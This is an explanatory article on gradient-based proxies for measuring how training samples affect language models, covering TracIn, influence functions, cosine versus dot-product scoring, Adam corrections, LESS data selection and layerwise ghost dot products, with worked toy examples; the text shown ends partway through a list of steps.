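# Gradient-based proxies for how training samples change a language model's parameters

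## What does it mean for a training sample to change a language model?

A language model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training makes many small corrections to them. Each training sample, meaning each item the model trains on, moves the parameters in some direction by some amount. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists several reasons to measure this change and its consequences, including finding influential samples, spotting test questions that leaked into the training data, and diagnosing failures without retraining the model. Exact measurement takes too much computation at the size of current models, so researchers use gradient-based proxies, which are estimates built from derivatives.

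### From text to probabilities

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer adds its output to its input vectors. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other positions in the text, and another part transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector a layer produces at one position is called a hidden state.

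The final hidden state goes to the output layer, a matrix that turns it into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives the model's next-token probabilities. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn, so the passage's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

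### One step on one token

Training needs a measure of how badly the model predicted a sample. For a single token this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step goes the other way:

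new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The step size is also called the learning rate. Training normally averages the gradients of a batch of samples before each step. The per-sample gradient is the gradient of one sample's loss or log-probability, and most of the proxies are computed from it.

A toy model shows how much a gradient can predict. Let the vocabulary hold three tokens, a, b and c, and let the three logits be the only parameters. All three start at zero, so each token has probability 1/3. Now train on token a. The derivative of log p(a) with respect to the logits is the one-hot vector for a, which has a one in the place of a and zeros elsewhere, minus the predicted probabilities:

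(1, 0, 0) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3)

This difference is the token residual. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) derives the same vector with the opposite sign as the gradient of the loss, and treats it as the force that a training example exerts on the model. The force is large when the model gave the token a low probability and shrinks to zero as that probability approaches one.

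A step of size η adds η times the residual to the logits. To first order, log p(a) rises by η times the squared length of the residual, which is η × (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 2η/3. This first-order estimate assumes that the slope at the starting point holds for the whole step. The exact rise is log 3 − log(1 + 2e^(−η)).

| Step size | Predicted rise in log p(a) | True rise | New probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|
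| 0.1 | 0.0667 | 0.0655 | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.547 | 0.576 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.909 |

At step size 0.1, the prediction is within two per cent of the actual change. At step size 3, it is twice the actual change and also impossible, because a log-probability rise of 2.0 would take the probability of a from 1/3 to 2.46. The slope flattens as the model grows more confident, and a first-order estimate does not include this flattening. For small steps the error is about η²/9, so a step ten times smaller makes the error about a hundred times smaller. Ren gives the general result that the neglected terms shrink with the square of the step size as long as the gradients stay bounded.

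### Fixed examples and sampled responses

The token a in the toy model was a fixed training example, chosen before training began, and the step raised its probability. Web documents and prompts with reference answers are also samples of this kind.

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers. For each prompt, it generates an answer, called a sampled response, and a grader scores it. The response's gradient is multiplied by a signed weight called the advantage, so that a training step makes a good response more probable and a bad one less probable. In the toy model, an advantage of −0.58 would turn the predicted rise of 0.0667 into a fall of about 0.04.

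A common way to set the weights is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The full objective also limits how much one update can gain from changing a response's probability, and it penalises drift away from a reference model. Suppose one response in a group of four is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the other three earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the rewards contribute no gradient.

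The weight of a sampled response therefore depends on the other responses in its group. The same correct answer gets a large weight if the others are wrong and no weight if they are all correct. In ordinary training, the weight of a fixed example doesn't depend on other examples in this way. The example may also be reused in a later pass over the data, whereas DeepSeekMath made a single update after each round of sampling and then drew new responses.

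### Three questions under one phrase

"This sample changed the model" can mean at least three things, each with its own ground truth. Discussions of training data often conflate them.

One measure of a sample's effect is how far, and in which direction, it moves the parameters. This movement is the parameters after a training step on the sample minus the parameters before it. In the toy model at step size 0.1, the movement is (0.067, −0.033, −0.033), with a length of 0.082. For plain gradient descent on a single sample, the per-sample gradient gives the movement exactly, because the movement is the negative gradient times the step size. But most large models train with AdamW, an optimizer that carries momentum over from earlier steps and rescales every coordinate separately, so the actual movement can point in a quite different direction from the negative gradient.

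That movement can also change the model's output on other inputs. Running the model on another input before and after the step gives the ground truth for this change. The step of 0.1 on token a lowers log p(b) by 0.034, although b appeared nowhere in the training data. Ren shows the same effect in a classifier of handwritten digits. One deliberately large step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, and hardly affected the prediction for an image of a 0. The effect can also be measured over a set of answers. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives, to first order, how training on one sample changes the probability that a model's answers fall within an acceptable set, such as the set of safe answers.

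The effect of a parameter change on the model's prediction for another text depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. A large change in a direction that the prediction does not depend on has no effect on it, while a small change in a sensitive direction can alter it considerably.

When most people ask where a model learned something, they want to know how the finished model would differ had it not been trained on a given sample. The direct test is to retrain the model without that sample. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats the effect of this removal as the gold-standard definition of a sample's influence.

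The effect of removing a sample from the training data can differ greatly from the effect of a single step on it. Suppose the toy model's training data contain token a twice, with one step of size 3 on each copy. The first step raises the probability of a from 0.333 to 0.909, an increase of 1.00 in log-probability. The second raises it only to 0.938. If the first copy is deleted, the step on the remaining copy starts from 0.333 and leaves the finished model at 0.909. Deleting the first copy therefore lowers the final log-probability by only 0.031, even though the step on that copy raised it by 1.00.

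Real training data contain many near-duplicates. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that dozens of differently worded articles may state where Marie Curie was born. Removing any one of them should make little difference to the model's ability to recall her birthplace, whatever that article's gradient was during training.

Even the removal effect can be defined in more than one way. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) leave a sample out of one training step and then finish the run with the same batches in the same order. This isolates a single use of the sample. Deleting the sample from the dataset removes every use, and retraining may also shuffle the data differently, which changes the finished model by itself. Anyone comparing two complete runs therefore has to separate the sample's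 effect from chance, usually by averaging over several runs.

Deng and colleagues also tested first-order estimates over a whole training run. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and compared the estimated effects of samples with the effects measured by leaving those samples out. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. An estimate that accounted for AdamW had a correlation of 0.665 at a learning rate of 0.0000005 and 0.276 at a learning rate twelve times higher. For an estimate that assumed plain gradient descent, the correlations were 0.330 and 0.156. As in the toy model, the estimates were worse with larger steps, and here the errors also accumulate over many steps.

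Removal is harder to define for sampled responses, because there is no fixed dataset to delete them from. If we leave out one response early in the run, a slightly different model writes all the later responses, so the rest of the training data changes too. Under GRPO, the other responses in the group would also get new advantages, because the group's mean changes. The effect of removing a response therefore depends on what the experimenter decides to hold constant.

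The established methods estimate different kinds of change. TracIn adds up estimated one-step effects across a training run, while influence functions estimate how the finished model would respond to a small change in one sample's weight. *LoRIF* (Li, Le et al., 2026) notes that the families of attribution methods address related but different questions. Close agreement with the full gradient is evidence that a proxy captures how the parameters move, but the proxy may still predict the results of retraining poorly.

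### What exact answers cost

A per-sample gradient has as many entries as the model has trainable parameters. At two bytes per entry, the gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes. One such gradient fits on a single large GPU, but a million take up 14 petabytes. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reports a similar size of 16 gigabytes per training example for a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 162 megabytes for GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

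Training runs can involve more than a million samples. The reinforcement learning run in DeepSeekMath used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 responses to each, so one pass over the questions would produce about 9.2 million responses. Li and colleagues worked with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples and a model of 70 billion parameters. Storing the full gradients for those examples would take about 530 petabytes.

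Researchers can recompute the gradients for each new question instead of storing them, but each question then requires another pass over the training data. The original training run does not help much, since it normally keeps only the combined gradient of each batch. A search for redundant data might also require comparing every sample with every other one, which means about 500 billion pairs for a million samples.

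Retraining takes far more compute. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data from different sources, reports that training a 1-billion-parameter model on 32 billion tokens took 233 GPU-hours, or just under 15 hours on 16 GPUs. Repeating that run a million times, leaving out a different sample each time, would take 233 million GPU-hours, or about 1,660 years on the same 16 GPUs. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that producing a 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A million such runs would cost $2.75 trillion.

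Fine-tuning takes much less compute than training from scratch, and an estimate can be tested by removing only some of the samples, so direct checks are possible on a modest scale. Heo and colleagues compared their scores with retraining on GPT-2, and Deng and colleagues measured the effect of leaving samples out on models up to the size of Llama 3.2-1B. Yu and colleagues avoided retraining for a somewhat larger model, with 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on invented facts that it could not have met before, so it could only have learned each fact from the documents that stated it. This establishes which documents the model learned a fact from, but it does not measure how much the finished model would lose if one of them were missing.

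## How does a product of two gradients estimate influence?

A training step on one sample also changes the model's loss on other texts, and the dot product of two gradients estimates by how much. The target is the text whose change in loss we want to estimate. It can be a test question, a small validation set or even the sample itself. Let g be the gradient of the sample's loss and g′ the gradient of the target's loss, both at the current parameters.

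### One training step

A plain gradient step moves the parameters by −ηg, where η is the step size. A Taylor expansion describes a function near a point by its slope there, then its curvature, then finer corrections. For the target's loss it gives:

change in target loss = −η (g′ · g) + ½ η² (gᵀ H′ g) + smaller terms

The dot product g′ · g multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. H′ is the Hessian of the target's loss, the matrix of second derivatives that measures its curvature. The proxy keeps only the first term, dropping the second-order term with H′ and all later terms. A positive dot product predicts that the step will lower the target's loss, and a negative one predicts that it will raise it.

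In the toy model with three equally likely tokens, the loss gradient is (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3) for token a and (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) for token b. Their dot product is −1/3, so a step of 0.1 on a should raise the loss on b by 0.0333. The true rise is 0.0345, and the second-order term of 0.0011 accounts for nearly all of the difference.

The estimate also closely matches the real change in loss on a small neural network. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained a 240,000-parameter classifier of handwritten digits and compared the first-order estimate with the real change in loss at each step, for 100 test images. The correlation was 0.978. This is the easy case, because errors can't accumulate within one step.

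For a batch of b samples, the first-order term is a sum in which each sample contributes η/b times the dot product of its gradient with the target gradient. The second-order term also contains products between pairs of samples. Without it, the estimate predicts that training on two identical samples will help twice as much as training on one. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a limitation of its method for selecting training data. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) keeps part of the second-order term when choosing a batch, so a candidate's score is lower if its update resembles those of samples already in the batch. The full Hessian is too large to compute, so *OptiSelect* replaces it with the identity matrix.

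### TracIn adds up the steps

A sample is usually used in several steps, and the model is different each time. TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, starts by defining a sample's ideal influence on a target as the total fall in the target's loss over all the steps that used the sample. If each step uses one sample, the influences of all the samples add up exactly to the fall in the target's loss over the whole run.

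In the toy run with two copies of token a, the two steps account for the whole improvement of 1.03, although deleting either copy would have reduced it by only 0.03. Pruthi and colleagues consider this a drawback of measuring influence by deletion, since copies can matter a great deal together even if no single copy does.

The ideal definition requires the target's loss before and after every step, so the experimenter would have to know the target before training starts. TracIn replaces each loss change with its first-order estimate, and its practical version uses only a few saved copies of the model, known as checkpoints:

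TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × g′ · g)

The method recomputes both gradients at each checkpoint. The formula assumes that, between neighbouring checkpoints, every sample appears once and the learning rate stays constant. It also does not account for sample order, so the two copies of token a would get equal scores.

Barez and colleagues warn that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate, and the choice of checkpoints matters. Gradients are tiny late in training, so scores from the final model alone can be noisy. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, an early checkpoint picked out more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one picked out more of the mislabelled trucks, probably because the model learned the classes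 at different times.

The main test of TracIn used training images of which 10 per cent had deliberately been given wrong labels. It ranked all the images by self-influence, which is a sample's TracIn score with itself as the target. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two rival methods. However, self-influence is just the squared length of a sample's gradient, added up over checkpoints. The test therefore confirms that mislabelled samples have long gradients, but it is weak evidence that gradient products between different samples rank them correctly.

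The TracIn formula gives a score to any text, including text that was never in the training data, so a score doesn't prove that the model trained on that text. If the model didn't, the score estimates the effect a training step on the text would have had.

### The influence function adds curvature

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from statistics to modern machine learning. Influence functions estimate how the trained model would change if one training sample counted for slightly more or less.

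Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over n samples. The average gradient is zero there. Now give one sample a small extra weight ε, which shifts the minimum by some amount Δ. At the new minimum the total gradient must be zero again:

average gradient at the new point + εg = 0

For a small shift, the average gradient at the new point is approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian of the average training loss. This gives HΔ + εg = 0, and therefore:

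Δ = −ε H⁻¹ g

Removing the sample means changing its weight by −1/n, so the minimum moves by H⁻¹g/n. Multiplying this shift by the target's gradient gives the change in the target's loss:

rise in target loss after removal ≈ (1/n) g′ᵀ H⁻¹ g

Replacing H⁻¹ with the identity matrix leaves only the dot product g′ · g, apart from the constant 1/n. The dot product would therefore give the same ranking as the influence function if the training loss curved equally in all directions, but in neural networks the loss curves more in some directions than in others.

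A product of two gradients can misestimate influence, as in the following example of a model with two parameters. Each of 101 samples has a quadratic loss with curvature 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. At the minimum of the average loss, the target's gradient is (1, 1), sample A's is (4, 0) and sample B's is (0, 2).

| Sample | Gradient | Dot product with target | With inverse curvature | Rise in target loss after removal |
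|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0.020 |

The dot product ranks A first, with twice the score of B, but retraining without B raises the target's loss five times as much as retraining without A. The last column is exact except that it treats the target's loss as linear near the minimum.

The dot product correctly predicts that a small step on A lowers the target's loss twice as much as the same step on B. The reversal comes from the rest of training. Whenever A moves the first parameter away from the minimum, the other samples' gradients strongly counteract the change, because the loss is steep in that direction. They counteract B's effect much less.

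A formula that Deng and colleagues use for whole training runs makes this precise. It places a factor (I − ηH) between the two gradients for every later step, where I is the identity matrix. With a step size η of 0.05, each later step halves what remains of A's push and leaves 95 per cent of B's. After ten more steps, A's 4 shrinks to 0.004 and B's 2 to 1.2. If the run uses a sample at every step, what remains of its pushes adds up to the inverse curvature along each parameter: 0.05 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 1/10 along the first and 0.05 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 1 along the second. TracIn adds up the pushes without this decay.

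Koh and Liang found a similar failure on real data, in a simple classifier that distinguishes images of the digits 1 and 7. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian every training image of a 7 appears to help the model recognise a given 7, and every image of a 1 appears to hurt. The full formula showed that many of the harmful images were other 7s that, as inputs to the model, were very different from the given one.

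The derivation of the influence function assumes a loss shaped like a single bowl and a model that has reached the bottom, and large neural networks satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang deal with this by adding a constant, the damping term, to the diagonal of H. Very strong damping makes the differences in curvature negligible, and the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product. The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so methods such as EK-FAC and DataInf approximate it. Many researchers leave H out entirely. *Influcoder* (2026), which trains a small text encoder to imitate gradient-based rankings, omits it because estimates of it can be unstable.

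### Dot product or cosine?

The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For a fixed target, a sample can score highly because its gradient points in a similar direction to the target's or because its gradient is very long. A sample with an extremely long gradient may therefore rank near the top for many unrelated targets. Pruthi and colleagues had this problem with misclassified training examples and filtered them out before looking at the results. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) reports that several dot-product scores, including the influence function, picked training examples with extremely long gradients. Cosine versions did better in its tests.

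*Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), a study of models that generate music, uses two rank correlations to check whether the training samples' overall scores mostly identify samples with long gradients. The first is between the scores and gradient length. The second is between the scores and the cosine of each sample's gradient with the average direction of the output gradients. If only the first correlation is high, the scores mostly identify samples with long gradients.

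In language data, much of the difference in gradient length comes from the number of tokens in a sample. The loss of an answer is usually the average over its tokens, and the gradients of different tokens partly cancel when averaged, so long answers tend to have short gradients. Xia and colleagues measured the effect of this on data selection for BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Randomly selected answers averaged 105 tokens, and a model trained on them scored 38.9. Selecting by dot product gave answers averaging 19 tokens and a lower score of 37.4. Selecting by cosine gave answers averaging 101 tokens and a score of 41.5.

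But a gradient's length also carries information. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1), sample C has gradient (0.01, 0.01) and sample D has gradient (3, 1). C's cosine with the target is 1, and D's is 0.89. Yet a plain gradient step on D lowers the target's loss 200 times as much as a step on C, because the model has almost nothing left to learn from C. The cosine shows only whether a sample pushes the parameters in a useful direction, not how much the loss would change.

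*CompassPlay* (2026) compared the dot product with cosine similarity in reinforcement learning. It rewards one model for proposing problems whose gradients match a reference gradient for the model that solves them. Accuracy on problems unlike the training problems was higher with the dot product until around step 160, when cosine overtook it. Over the last quarter of the run, cosine averaged 48.1 per cent and the dot product 45.2 per cent. The comparison rests on one pair of runs with the same random seed, so the gap could partly be chance.

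### Adam changes the step

The one-step estimate and TracIn both assume that the parameters move along the negative gradient. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls TracIn's starting assumptions of one sample per step and plain gradient descent unrealistic. AdamW, the usual choice for large models, is a variant of Adam, which keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares and moves each parameter by:

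−η × m / (√v + a tiny constant)

The first-order expansion still works, but the change in the parameters is no longer −ηg, so we have to multiply the target's gradient by the actual Adam update. In the two-parameter example, suppose √v has settled at 8 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. If we ignore momentum, A's gradient of (4, 0) becomes an update of (0.5, 0), while B's stays at (0, 2). B now has the larger product with the target, even for a single step. On the first step, m and √v come from the same gradient, so Adam keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves every parameter by about the same amount.

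The sample's effect on later steps is harder to work out. Its gradient stays in m and v for many steps after the sample is used. It also enters v as a square, so removing the sample from a batch changes the denominators as well as the numerators. Deng and colleagues follow a small change in the gradient through the parameters and both running averages. On GPT-2, with a learning rate of 0.00001, this raised the estimates' rank correlation with the measured effects of leaving samples out, from 0.48 to 0.84.

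The measured error of plain gradient products under Adam depends on the comparison. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the change in loss after explicit one-step Adam updates. Plain gradient products had a correlation of 0.84 with these changes, while an estimate that included Adam's update rule had a correlation above 0.99. The abstract highlights a much lower correlation, 0.11, between scores from two separate training runs, one with Adam and one with plain gradient descent. Because the two runs also produce different models, this figure overstates the error from using the wrong formula within a single run.

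The choice of optimizer can also make samples hard to tell apart. The Lion optimizer uses only the sign of a mixture of momentum and the new gradient. Fan and colleagues prove that when momentum dominates the mixture, all candidates produce nearly the same update and therefore nearly the same score. In their experiments with models of up to 720 million parameters, scores based on AdamW selected data best even when they trained the models with Muon, a different optimizer.

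### How LESS selects training data

LESS, the method of Xia and colleagues, combines these corrections. Its purpose is to pick, from a large collection of instructions and answers, the samples that will best teach a particular skill. The user supplies a few examples of the skill as the target. The method then has five steps:

1. Train the model briefly on a random 5 per cent of the collection, for four passes, and save a checkpoint after each. This warm-up uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For Llama-2-7B, these contain 135 million parameters, about 2 per cent of the model's size.
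2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate's gradient and turn it into the update that Adam would make, using the running averages from the warm-up. For the target examples, compute the plain gradient.
3. Compress every vector to 8,192 numbers by multiplying it with a random matrix of +1s and −1s, which approximately preserves dot products.
4. Take the cosine between each candidate's Adam update and the target's average gradient. Multiply it by the learning rate and add up the results over the four checkpoints. If the target has several subtasks, keep the candidate's best score on any of them.
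5. Train the final model on the top 5 per cent of candidates.

The method uses Adam's running averages to choose training data, but those averages depend on the data the model has already seen. A short warm-up run on random data supplies usable averages. Without the warm-up, selecting data with scores from the original model led to an average result of 46.2, hardly better than the 46.0 from random selection.

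Xia and colleagues applied LESS to about 270,000 samples and tested the resulting models on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), TydiQA (questions in many languages) and BBH.

| Model and test | Random 5% | LESS 5% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, TydiQA | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, BBH | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
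| Mistral-7B, TydiQA | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B, BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection every time, and for Mistral-7B it also beat training on the full dataset. For Llama-2-7B, the full dataset was better on two of the three tests. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on a single GPU and storing them took 17.7 gigabytes, after which selecting data for a new skill took less than a minute.

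Replacing the dot product with the cosine raised the average score from 45.7 to 49.3, a larger gain than the Adam adjustment gave. In a separate comparison, with a warm-up on all the data, that adjustment raised the average from 49.7 to 50.5, and on TydiQA the plain gradient was slightly better. These results don't prove that the scores accurately predict changes in loss, because a selection method only needs to put enough useful samples in its top 5 per cent. Xia and colleagues also note that a lower loss on the target examples doesn't always bring higher accuracy.

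### A measure without a target

Every score so far depends on a target, but no single test set represents everything a model should learn during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's parameters at the end of the training run as the reference. It defines a batch's influence as how much the batch's update reduces the squared distance to those final parameters.

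Let d be the vector from the current parameters to the final ones, and let Δ be the batch's update. The squared distance is |d|² before the update and |d − Δ|² after it. Expanding the second square gives |d|² − 2Δ · d + |Δ|², so the reduction is:

influence of the batch = 2Δ · d − |Δ|²

The first term is large if the update points towards the final parameters, and the second penalizes long updates. The expansion is exact because a squared distance has no terms beyond the second order.

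To divide this among the samples, Nishida and colleagues assume plain gradient descent, so that the batch's update is the sum of the samples' updates. Sample k, with update Δₖ, gets:

influence of sample k = 2Δₖ · d − Δₖ · Δ

Suppose the final parameters are (3, 4) away from the current ones, and two samples contribute updates of (1, 1) and (1, −1). The batch's update is (2, 0), which reduces the squared distance from 25 to 17. The first sample scores 14 − 2 = 12 and the second scores −2 − 2 = −4, which add up to the reduction of 8. The second sample moved the model away from its final state. The penalty, which is the 2 subtracted from each score, depends on the rest of the batch, so the same sample can score differently in a different batch.

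Public models come with only occasional checkpoints, so the practical version computes each sample's gradient at the last checkpoint before the model saw it. It also replaces Δ with the whole movement from that checkpoint to the next, treating all the training between them as one large batch. Nishida and colleagues tested this approximation by retraining parts of a run of their smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Its rank correlation with the exact values was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late.

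They then applied the measure to 18 configurations of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints and training data. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, average influence peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Until about step 70,000, around 1 per cent of samples or fewer moved the model away from its final parameters, but near the end 8 to 10 per cent did. Texts about science and computing were common among the lowest-scoring samples in the first half of training, and literature became more common among them later. The models with 410 million parameters or more showed broadly the same shift. In the two smallest models, the share of science and computing texts among low-scoring samples rose towards the end instead.

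These rankings depend heavily on which checkpoint is treated as the endpoint. When Nishida and colleagues measured distance to the checkpoint at step 140,000 instead of the final one, the rankings hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.997 with the originals. The correlation fell to 0.57 with step 120,000 as the reference and to −0.55 with step 30,000, so in the last case samples that had scored well tended to score badly. A high score therefore means that a sample pushed the model towards the chosen checkpoint, which need not be the best available model.

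Distance between parameters is also an imperfect measure of changes in the model's behaviour. Nishida and colleagues scored the same samples with TracIn-style products against validation texts from four subjects. The results varied by subject and didn't consistently show the shift from literature to science. The models were also trained with Adam, while the division among samples assumes plain gradient descent.

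## How does a sample's gradient divide across the layers?

The entries of a per-sample gradient belong to separate layers, and in most layers a few much shorter vectors determine all of that layer's entries. This lets us calculate the exact dot product of two samples' gradients without building either gradient, and see how much each layer contributes to it.

### One layer at one token position

Most of a transformer's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a matrix of weights. Let a be the input at one token position, W the matrix and z = Wa the output. The ith entry of z is a sum that includes the weight in row i and column j times the jth entry of a, so the derivative of the loss with respect to this weight is the jth entry of a times the derivative of the loss with respect to the ith entry of z.

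The derivatives with respect to all the entries of z form the error signal, e. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, works out the error signal of each layer in turn, starting from the loss and moving backwards through the model. The layer's gradient is then the outer product of the two vectors, a table that contains every entry of e multiplied by every entry of a:

gradient of W = e aᵀ

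Suppose one sample has error signal (1, 0) and input (1, 2), while another has error signal (1, 1) and input (2, 1). The first sample's gradient is a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0). The second sample's gradient has rows (2, 1) and (2, 1). Multiplying the matrices entry by entry and adding the products gives 1×2 + 2×1 + 0 + 0 = 4.

There is a shorter way to get the same number. The dot product of the error signals is 1, the dot product of the inputs is 4, and 1 × 4 = 4. This works for any two outer products:

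(e aᵀ) · (e′ a′ᵀ) = (e · e′) × (a · a′)

*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula to compress a model while preserving its influence scores. If two samples' inputs to a layer are orthogonal, the product is zero and the samples don't affect each other through that layer, whatever their error signals are. If their inputs are similar but their error signals point in opposite directions, a step on one sample raises the loss on the other.

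Other kinds of layer need small changes. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for data attribution, treats the input of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, as a one-hot vector for the token. The dot product of two such inputs is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ, so the gradients of two samples with no tokens in common have a dot product of zero in this layer. Normalisation layers, which rescale the hidden state, have only one weight per feature, so it is easier to build their gradients directly.

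### Whole sequences

A linear layer uses the same weights at every token position, so its gradient for a sequence is the sum of the outer products at all positions. Multiplying two such sums gives one term for every pair of positions, with t running over the first sequence and s over the second:

layer's dot product = sum over t and s of (eₜ · e′ₛ) × (aₜ · a′ₛ)

The multiplication has to come before the sum over tokens. If the first sample from the example gets a second token, with error signal (0, 1) and input (1, 0), and the other sample stays the same, the two position pairs contribute 1 × 4 and 1 × 2, for a total of 6. Adding up the first sample's error signals and inputs separately before multiplying gives (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the result is 2 × 6 = 12. This result is wrong because it also pairs each token's error signal with the other token's input, and those combinations are not part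 of the gradient.

A training token's share of the score is the sum of the terms for that token. Liu and colleagues calculated these shares for an encyclopedia paragraph about the plain maskray, a stingray. The target was the word "shrimp" at the end of a sentence about what the animal eats. The tokens with the largest shares were a fragment of "hunts", the fragment "mask" and two occurrences of "of", while "shrimp" came sixth. When they included an approximation of the inverse curvature, the score concentrated on "of caridean", the words just before "shrimp" in the paragraph. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that common words can account for much of a plain gradient product.

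### Adding up the layers

The dot product over all parameters has one term per parameter, so we can group the terms by layer:

total dot product = sum over layers of each layer's dot product

With a second layer added to the single-token example, the error signals are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 2).

| | Error signals | Inputs | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
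| Layer 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Layer 2 | −1 | 3 | −3 | −0.67 |
| Both layers | | | 1 | 0.08 |

The samples reinforce each other in the first layer and conflict in the second. These effects mostly cancel, so the total of 1 makes the samples look nearly unrelated. The cancellation also makes the total sensitive to errors in either layer. If an approximation overestimated the conflict in the second layer by half, the total would be −0.5 and the predicted effect would have the wrong sign.

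Cosines don't add up in the same way. The average of the two layers' cosines is −0.05, while the cosine of the whole gradients is +0.08. The whole cosine is a sum of the layers' cosines, each weighted by the lengths of that layer's two gradients, so layers with long gradients count most. A method that averages cosines over layers therefore measures something different from gradient similarity.

The split by layer is useful for data selection. In the example, a training step that applied the sample's gradient only to the first layer would lower the target's loss by an estimated 4η instead of η. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this while fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions, with dialogue summaries as the target. At every step they dropped the lower-scoring half of the batch, either for the whole model or separately in each layer. Both versions worked better than training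 on the full batch. Selecting separately in each layer worked best, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 5.11 on the target, compared with 6.31 without selection.

The split assumes that each weight belongs to only one layer. Some models use the same matrix for the embedding and output layers. The gradient of that matrix is the sum of a contribution from each use, so the dot product also contains cross terms between the two contributions.

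### Ghost dot products

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses these identities to score samples during training. It starts from the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's total gain among its members. A sample's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding it to a subset of the training data, taken over all possible subsets. Calculating it exactly would require retraining the model on each subset.

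Wang and colleagues instead calculate a sample's Shapley value for each training step and add up the values over the run. To first order, a sample contributes the same amount to a step whichever other samples are in the batch, so averaging its contribution over subsets of the batch changes nothing. Its value for the step is therefore the learning rate times the dot product of its gradient with a validation sample's gradient. TracIn adds up the same first-order estimate, so the remaining problem is to calculate the dot products efficiently.

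The obvious method runs backpropagation separately for every sample, which loses the speed of processing a batch together. The ghost dot product needs only one backward pass for the whole batch:

1. Add the validation sample to the batch and run the model on all of them.
2. Add up the losses and run backpropagation from the sum. One sample's loss doesn't depend on another sample's hidden states, so the derivative of the sum with respect to a sample's layer output is that sample's own error signal.
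3. In each layer, combine the inputs and error signals with the formula for position pairs, then add up the layers.

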